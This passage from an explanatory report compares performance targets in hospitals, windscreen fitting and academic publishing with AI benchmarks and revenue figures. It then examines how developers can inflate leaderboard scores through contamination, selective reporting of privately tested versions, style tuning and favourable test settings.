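Bevan and Hood pointed out that nobody had checked the data systematically, so it was impossible to say how much of the reported improvement was genuine. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues addressed that question for planned operations by comparing changes in England and Scotland. Scotland had a similar health service but did not publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. The comparison allows for anything that affected both countries, such as new surgical techniques. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers looked for signs that hospitals had diverted effort from less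 closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health, and found none.

Both accounts can be right, because Propper and colleagues studied planned operations, while much of the gaming that Bevan and Hood described concerned ambulances and emergency departments. National statistics would also not show the harm to 25 patients at one eye hospital, which staff recorded on clinical incident forms.

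Later evidence on emergency departments is more favourable than the stories of queuing ambulances suggest. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the unusual number of patients whose recorded stay ended just before four hours. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by about 14%. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading hospitals to admit some patients who would otherwise have gone home. The estimate depends on predicting the pattern of waits without a target, which nobody observed. But deaths are a very good audit measure here, because they matter far more than the wait itself and a hospital can't easily misreport them.

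### Piece rates at Safelite

In 1994 and 1995, Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched its installers from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Because it introduced the new pay at different times in different places, Edward Lazear could compare the same installers before and after the change. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), he found that output per worker rose by 44%.

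About half of the rise in output came from existing installers working faster. Most of the rest came from changes in who worked at Safelite, since fast installers could now earn more there and had more reason to join or stay. An experiment on a fixed group of workers would have missed this effect. The company guaranteed a minimum wage close to the old wage, so slower installers lost little. A typical installer's pay rose by about 10%, much less than output did, and profits increased.

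Paying installers per windscreen gives them a reason to rush. At Safelite, however, a badly fitted windscreen usually leaked or broke soon afterwards, and the company could tell from its records who had installed it. That installer then had to replace it without further pay, so saving ten minutes through careless work would lose them more time later. Lazear found no fall in quality. This arrangement depends on defects appearing quickly and on one person being clearly responsible, and neither condition holds when a pupil is poorly taught.

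### Counting academic papers in Australia

In the 1990s, Australia began to distribute part of its university research funding based on each university's number of publications, regardless of quality. Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003) found that Australia's share of the world's journal articles then rose. The increase was greatest in seldom-cited journals, and Australia's citations per article fell behind those of comparable countries. Butler concluded that universities had responded to the formula by publishing more papers with less influence. The study became a standard example of a measure that backfired.

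Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with more years of data in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* They found that the number of Australian papers and their citation impact had increased after the change, and argued that any effect of the formula on quality was positive. Butler and several other researchers rejected this, partly because they disagreed about when the formula would have begun to affect what academics published. The result depends on the date chosen, since a paper can take years to write and several more to collect citations.

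Neither side had a comparison as good as the Scottish one, because the formula applied to all of Australia. Other university reforms took place at about the same time, and citations are only a rough measure of a paper's worth. The Australian case is therefore weak evidence on whether paying for publications lowers or raises quality.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Where gains were real, the easiest way to raise the measure was usually to do the work. An installer can hardly record a windscreen as fitted without fitting it, and patients want shorter waits for operations for their own sake. In Baker's terms, the measure and the outcome are closely aligned in these cases. A test score is useful mainly as a sign of what students have learned, and Kentucky's teachers had an easier way to raise scores, which was to teach what they expected to be on the test.

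Who records the result also matters. The teachers in India never handled the tests that determined their bonuses, whereas ambulance services timed themselves and Chicago's teachers had access to their own pupils' answer sheets. Outside testing in India cost about 5,000 rupees per school each year, less than the 6,000 to 10,000 for the bonuses.

Targets also require that the people under pressure be able to improve the outcome. Ho and Polikoff point out that a low score may reflect either a lack of commitment or a lack of support, and that it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. A bonus can address a lack of commitment. But if teachers are already working hard and don't know how to do better, they can change little except their test preparation, which may be one reason the American trials found so little effect.

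Finally, somebody has to monitor the work that the reward leaves out, or the people who neglect it have to bear the consequences. Safelite made installers redo bad work, but Bristol's managers faced no penalty for a missed follow-up.

Targets with a sharp threshold can produce real gains as well as gaming. The eight-minute and four-hour rules both led to bunching and gaming, yet the four-hour rule seems to have saved lives. A target can be worth having despite the gaming if enough people respond by doing the work it was meant to encourage.

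These conditions come from a few cases that differ in many other ways. The Indian trial combined low initial effort, a carefully designed test, outside examiners and a bonus without a pass mark, so we can't tell from it which of these a cheaper scheme could omit.

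## How do benchmark scores and growth figures bring money to AI companies?

Unlike the Indian teachers, who could calculate their bonus from a formula, AI developers can't calculate what a benchmark score will earn them, because nobody has promised to pay for it. A score brings in money only when it influences a decision, such as a company's choice of model or a fund's choice of investment, and the people deciding have other information too. Sales figures influence investors in the same indirect way. The strength of the incentive depends on how much weight buyers and investors give to each number, and the evidence on that is patchy.

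### Launch announcements and corporate buyers

Developers clearly think scores help sell models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified became a regular part of launch posts and sales presentations. The benchmark gives a model real bug reports and change requests from open-source software projects, and grades its answers with each project's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic put the score among the headline numbers in their release notes, and the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use.

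When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's score on a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, that developers had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies published the scores anyway, perhaps because buyers expect them and would wonder why they were missing. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for competitors' models and did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks, so nobody outside the company can verify the improvement.

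Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, the executives who run companies' computer systems, as evidence that buyers use these scores. This appears to be *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The survey found that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks, such as the LM Arena leaderboard, as an "initial filter" for models. Buyers then ran their own tests and asked employees for feedback. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one executive said that all the models were now good enough for most tasks.

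This kind of filter makes a score matter most to a developer on the edge of a buyer's shortlist. The shortlist may also have lasting effects. Buyers told Wang and colleagues that they had become more reluctant to change models because they had written pages of instructions for the one they used.

The survey is reasonable evidence that scores influence purchases, but it can't show how many sales a higher score brings. It records what executives said about their own decisions, and its publisher, a16z, had a financial interest in the subject. The Decoder notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and a few weeks before the survey appeared, a16z had co-led an investment in the company behind LM Arena.

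### Investment, research grants and staff pay

The effect of benchmark scores on valuations has been assumed rather than shown. A better model usually scores higher and also sells better, so investors who pay more after a strong result may be responding to the sales they expect. To isolate the effect of the score, a researcher would need a case where the score changed but the model stayed the same.

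The best-known market reaction to a new model doesn't meet that test. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value in a day as investors reacted with alarm to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose scores rivalled OpenAI's. But DeepSeek had published the scores a week earlier, and much of the alarm was about how little it said it had spent on training.

Commentators often link valuations to growth with similar confidence. An article in The Next Web asserts that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 rested on growth assumptions, with the company aiming to raise annual revenue from about $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030. The valuation was about 34 times revenue, but that ratio only records what investors paid, not why they paid it. It doesn't show that each extra $1 billion of revenue adds $34 billion to the company's value.

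Scores have helped to attract public research money for decades. David Donoho's essay *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman, recounts how the American defence research agency DARPA returned to funding speech recognition in the 1980s after a long period of distrust. DARPA required teams to work on shared data, and a separate government agency scored their results. Officials could then show that the money was producing progress. This history suggests that measurable results kept a whole field funded, but it doesn't show that teams with higher scores received larger grants.

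Benchmark scores affect staff pay mainly through company shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Employees with shares gain from a benchmark result if it raises the valuation, so the evidence that scores increase their pay is no stronger than the evidence that scores attract investment. AI developers rarely publish their bonus criteria for researchers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them pay for scores directly.

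### Who pays for the measurement?

AI developers often have a closer relationship with the people who measure their models than the teachers in Andhra Pradesh had with their examiners. Those teachers neither hired the examiners nor saw the tests in advance.

LM Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks models by users' votes. The company that took it over raised $100 million in May 2025, in a round led by a16z and the university's investment office. That September it began selling evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, so its paying customers can include the developers it ranks. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The company had promised that the leaderboard would not favour any provider, and it has a commercial reason to keep that promise,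 since a ranking that nobody trusts would be worth little. But customers could still influence smaller decisions, such as which kinds of question get their own ranking, without changing any votes.

The dispute over FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, concerned secrecy as well as money. The research institute Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that OpenAI was involved.

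Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until about the time of the o3 launch, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set to check OpenAI's results. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned but would not receive the solutions to 50 of them.

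Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. That version was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, so the lower score doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on the problems. Developers will probably go on funding some benchmarks, because problems written by experts are expensive and few others have as much money or as much use for them, but outsiders can't check a verbal promise not to train on them.

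### What annualised revenue measures

Investors also want evidence that a developer is growing. They treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal of demand at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Annualised revenue is the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, as defined in Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*.

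Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows steadily from $1 billion in January to $3.75 billion in December. Its annualised revenue in December, which is that month's revenue multiplied by 12, is $45 billion, although it took in only $28.5 billion during the year. The annualised figure is the better guide to next year's revenue if customers stay, but it is much too high if they leave. It also depends on the length of the month. A company that earns a steady $100 million a day has annualised revenue of $33.6 billion in a 28-day February and $37.2 billion in March, an 11% rise that comes entirely from the three extra days.

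A second choice is how to count sales through partners. Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing), and the provider keeps part of the price. The developer can record the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost, which is gross counting, or record only what it receives, which is net counting. In the example below, customers spend $60 million a month with the developer directly and $40 million through a provider that keeps a quarter of that $40 million.

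| $ million | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales in the month | 60 | 60 |
| Sales through the provider | 40 | 30 |
| Revenue for the month | 100 | 90 |
| Annualised revenue | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Provider's cut, annualised, recorded as a cost | 120 | – |
| Left for the developer | 1,080 | 1,080 |

The developer has the same amount of money whichever way it counts revenue. But if the provider demanded half of each sale instead of a quarter, the developer would lose $120 million a year while its annualised revenue under gross counting stayed at $1.2 billion. Managers judged on the gross figure have less reason to resist such a demand.

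Accounting rules allow a company to count either the full price of a sale made through a partner or only its own share, depending on who controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees itself as the seller in these sales and counts the full price, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business could reasonably reach different conclusions.

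### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In August 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report on OpenAI's annualised revenue and said the figures strengthened the company's plans to list on the stock market. In September, Axios and other outlets put annualised revenue at $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was close to $50 billion.

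The $20 billion difference came from how revenue was counted, not from lost sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. It therefore included partners' sales in full, but the news reports didn't mention this. A reader who compared the $70 billion with August's $40 billion would have inferred growth of 75% in about six weeks, whereas net revenue grew by about 25%.

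The counting method could affect which company looked larger. Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of $65 billion for July. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net counting would reduce that figure by 6% to 10%, to about $60 billion. OpenAI's September revenue was therefore higher than Anthropic's July revenue under gross counting but lower under net counting. Net counting reduced OpenAI's figure by a much larger share, which suggests that partners kept more of each dollar of its sales.

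The correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to an experiment, because the published number changed and the business did not. It is more direct evidence than any that connects a benchmark score to a valuation. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that shares in Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5% that day. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 8%, and the Nasdaq index fell 1.25%. The market had opened lower before the report appeared, so the correction can't explain the whole decline. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the episode shows only how investors valued the companies around it.

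### False claims and unrepresentative numbers

American regulators have acted against companies that lied about AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when it completed effectively none and contract workers abroad did the work by hand.

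In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, but imposed no fine. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising to consumers, alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general writing, barely better than chance. Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of text, but the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Its settlement with the FTC requires the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy.

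The claim Saniger allegedly made was false however it is interpreted. An accuracy figure like Workado's could be correct for academic papers and still mislead a customer who wants to check a blog post. The most common problem with benchmark scores is likewise that they are correct but misleading. For example, a developer that runs a test five times and publishes the best result has reported a score that its model really achieved. OpenAI's $70 billion figure was also fair to use in a comparison with Anthropic, as long as it came with an explanation of the counting method.

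In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading investors covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by what they omit, but not pure silence. An investor or regulator would still have to show that the omitted fact mattered. That is much easier when a company has hidden a roomful of workers than when it has left out four lower scores, so the threat of prosecution probably deters selective reporting less than it deters lying.

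### What does a stock market listing add?

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and sold shares worth $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading.

Listing on a stock exchange makes these measures more reliable because a listed company must publish accounts in a standard form, while a private one can choose which growth figures to give investors and when. Mills expects public investors to prefer actual revenue to annualised revenue, and warns that the second-quarter operating profit Anthropic had reportedly described to investors excluded the cost of paying staff in shares. Excluding such costs can make a loss look like a profit.

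Going public also strengthens the reward for meeting expectations. Shareholders see a new price every trading day, analysts publish forecasts, and employees can eventually sell their shares on the open market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and that prediction markets' estimate of its value nevertheless fell by about 4% on the news. When investors expect growth that fast, any delay to a profitable product is costly.

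Critics fear that safety will suffer. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Jeremy Stein's model of short-sighted managers gives this concern some support, because investors can see a late product more easily than a skipped safety test. Mowshowitz thinks that the prospect of a listing had already changed what Anthropic said, and that its filing played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

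Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three safeguards:

- **Public benefit status.** The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** Trustees with no financial stake in the company generally elect and remove a majority of its directors.
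- **Founder control.** A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the audience on the first day of trading that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duty. That would make sense only if they expected the duty to constrain the company.

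Others doubt that it will. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) collects comments that several of them made to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that the trustees have no say in day-to-day decisions. The law professor Ann Lipton said that the trust and the founders hold the power, so outsiders must decide whether to trust them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The public benefit duty is also hard to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it, not the people it is meant to protect.

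The safeguards keep shareholders from voting out Anthropic's leaders after a bad quarter. They do less to limit the leaders' own financial interest, because founders and employees who hold shares still gain when the price rises. In Stein's model, the temptation to inflate results depends on how much insiders are about to sell. Existing shareholders supplied only 2.4% of the shares in the November offering, so the temptation should grow when employees start selling more.

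## How can a benchmark score rise without a better model?

AI developers control many of the conditions under which their models are benchmarked, whereas Kentucky's schools did not set the conditions of the state test. Developers choose the training data, the version of the model to submit, how long it can run on each question and which results to publish.

A benchmark score can rise in several ways without the model becoming more useful. The training data may include the benchmark's questions, which is called contamination. A developer can test many versions and publish only the best score, which is called selective reporting. The developer can also tailor the model's answers to please graders, or run the test under favourable conditions. Much of the public evidence on the first three comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes that is now called Arena.

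### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Counting each model's wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that, according to Arena's *FAQ*, resembles the ratings of chess players. It gives each model a strength π, so that the chance of model i beating model j is

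πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into ratings, on a scale where a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points. If model A has a strength of 16 and model B a strength of 9, their ratings differ by 100 points, and A should win 16/(16 + 9), or 64%, of their contests. If B is stronger than C by the same ratio, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

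Arena's ratings are comparable only if the models face similar questions. English prompts fell from over 80% of Arena's total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a model that Arena stopped testing early keeps a rating based on the older mix. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They then simulated four models while the mix of tasks shifted. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, although no model had become better or worse.

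### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, with 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the researchers also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. Models can answer this wrongly, so the counts are approximate.

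"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Arena and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Meta ran these tests shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and then published only one score, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions of a model. Each version's rating is the same true level plus noise, which depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 10 ratings will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, and the highest of 27 about 2.

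The noise depends on the number of votes. Over 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a model's win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the noise is about 11 points. The highest-rated of 10 identical versions would be rated about 17 points too high, and the highest-rated of 27 about 22 points too high.

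A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, but it can matter a good deal on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is right, but a developer that can publish the higher rating still gains four places from that noise.

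Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so the second version was probably better at winning votes. When versions differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best is real. The table shows how much of the expected gain is real and how much is noise for the best of 27 versions, when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points.

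| Standard deviation of the versions' true levels | Best version's measured lead over the average version | Real part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

Arena's operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, and that Arena does. The last row supports them, at least if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. But a developer that submits only one version gets neither the real gain from choosing among versions nor the boost from noise, so a rival with slightly weaker models can rank above it by submitting several.

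The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent results, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The operators reply that these numbers depend on a spread of ratings the researchers chose arbitrarily. The two results imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points. Both are well above the 11 points of noise from 1,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between versions.

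LMArena puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the same bell-curve calculation gives. It also points out that the inflation fades as new votes arrive. If a model is rated 22 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, another 9,000 votes should bring the excess down to about 2. However, developers announce their ratings at launch, before most of those votes are cast.

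### What Arena changed

The operators denied favouring large developers. They said any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for, that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine such models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. The operators' reply gives some support to this conclusion, because they promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer could test several versions.

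They also promised to label some new ratings as provisional. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the rating "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In July 2025, Arena began to give less weight to contests involving models that appear often, so that the ratings represent all models more equally. It now keeps a public list of retired models.

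Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit the number of private versions (they suggested three at a time) and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither change. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions in private, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its rating settles. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that a rating may move, but not whether the developer tried two versions or 27, which they would need to know to estimate how far it might fall.

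### Training on the questions

Contamination adds the most to the scores of the weakest models. Suppose a model can solve a share s of a benchmark's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share c, spread evenly across easy and hard questions. Memorising an answer helps only where the model would otherwise have failed, so its score is

s + c(1 − s)

If two models have each memorised a tenth of the answers, one that could solve 60% of the questions unaided scores 64%, and one that could solve 20% scores 28%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and people discuss and repost benchmark questions online.

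Chatbot Arena can be contaminated even though its users can ask something new every time, because they often repeat one another. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer that trains on one month's prompts is therefore training on some of the next month's test.

Developers also had very unequal access to those prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Private versions increase a developer's share because each one takes part in additional contests. A developer that runs its own models for Arena sees every prompt sent to them, but if another company runs them, the developer may have to request the data and can get only 20% of it.

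LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. The researchers' own figure is close to this, at 38.6%, when it includes the 8.9% that went to fully open-source models. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers.

To estimate how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, one from the copy and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. As a check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

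| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is a controlled test of mild contamination, because the models trained on questions like those in the test rather than on the test itself. MMLU is an imperfect check because it doesn't involve conversation. The Arena examples may have taught the model to answer everyday requests better, which would be a real improvement that a multiple-choice test could miss.

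The operators object that the result does not show that anyone could double a win rate on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has no human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

More recently, developers themselves have reported signs of contamination, including the evidence of memorisation that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged alongside their SWE-Bench Pro scores in 2026. Models that can search the web may also find a published answer during the test, even if it was never in their training data. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes one precaution against this. When Meta tested its 2026 model Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, it let the model browse but blocked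 four websites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, where people share benchmark data. The model could still have found any copies on other sites.

### Tuning answers to please voters

Arena's voters judge answers by reading them and may not check every claim, so a developer can gain votes by changing how a model presents its answers. Users complained that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. In response, LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the ranking changed once it controlled for the length and formatting of answers.

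The method estimates the effect of style alongside the models' ratings. In the ordinary calculation, the odds that one model beats another depend only on their ratings. The adjusted calculation also includes differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings would predict, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

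LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.24 compared with 0.03 for headings. A very positive tone helped slightly and a negative one hurt. The number of emojis made almost no difference after controlling for the other factors.

These adjustments can also remove credit for real quality. An answer may be longer because it is more complete, and the calculation cannot fully separate voters who like long answers from voters who like thorough ones. The adjustments cover only the features that someone thought to include. In May 2026, after adding votes from a new kind of session, Arena found and corrected two more biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had just been talking to.

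Llama 4 shows how far a developer could take this kind of tuning. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it reported an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025). Customers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. After complaints, Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests and said that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to voters and should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). The Decoder found that the ranked version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

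The operators then added the version that customers could download. AI News reports that it ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two versions came from the same family, so much of the fall in rank probably came from the tuning. Some of it could also have come from choosing the best of 27 ratings.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not forbid customised versions. It adds that Meta had labelled this one experimental but had not explained that the rating did not apply to the model it was giving away. Meta replied that it often experimented with different versions and that this one, which it had optimised for chat, also performed well on Arena.

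In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder reports that LeCun was openly critical of the company by then, but the difference between the ranked and released versions is known independently of his account.

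Arena has since closed this gap. A developer that wants a rating published before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The rule doesn't stop a developer from tuning the model it releases to suit Arena's voters. Customers then at least get the model that earned the rating, although they may not want longer answers.

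### Favourable test conditions

Most benchmarks have a fixed answer key or automatic tests instead of voters, so an attractive style does little to raise a score. But the same model can still get very different scores depending on how many attempts it gets at each question, how long it works and what tools it can use.

A benchmark score can rise because the model gets more attempts at each problem. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and one success in k attempts counts as a pass, its expected score is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% for one attempt, 51% for two and 83% for five. Real models gain less because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems. For Muse Spark, Meta counted one attempt on most benchmarks, two on ARC-AGI-2 and five on ZeroBench, following the practice of those two benchmarks. It explained this in a separate document, so a reader who saw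 only the scores could not tell that they allowed different numbers of attempts.

Effort settings control how much computing a model uses before it answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark's score on Humanity's Last Exam at 39.9% in its "thinking" mode, behind 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's own figure was 58% in "contemplating" mode, in which the system generates solutions, revises them repeatedly and combines the results. The higher score may be accurate, but it does not show what a customer gets from the ordinary mode.

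When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported time per task as well as benchmark scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer running time therefore does not explain the newer model's higher score.

Safety settings can also affect scores. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, while Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safety settings, scored 60.9%.

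A developer can also make its model look better by comparing it with weaker rivals. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it said the model beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning, and older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas. Fortune (2026) points out that Meta did not say how the model compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models, and that it trailed them on at least one coding leaderboard.

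### Comparing launch tables

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first days of September 2026, and each published a table comparing its model with others. The new models' scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The AI researcher Benjamin Marie warned against reading these scores as a ranking. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) shows that the tables mixed the developers' own tests with figures from public leaderboards and from one another's announcements.

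Google states in its notes that it took one rival's score directly from Anthropic's launch announcement. OpenAI's table repeats a run of four Terminal-Bench scores exactly as Anthropic had printed them, which Marie treats as strong evidence of copying. Reusing a published score is reasonable if the test was the same. But a developer may spend weeks finding the best settings for its new model and then compare the result with an older score for a rival's model run at lower effort.

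The tables sometimes disagree widely about the same model, as these scores for two models released before September show.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
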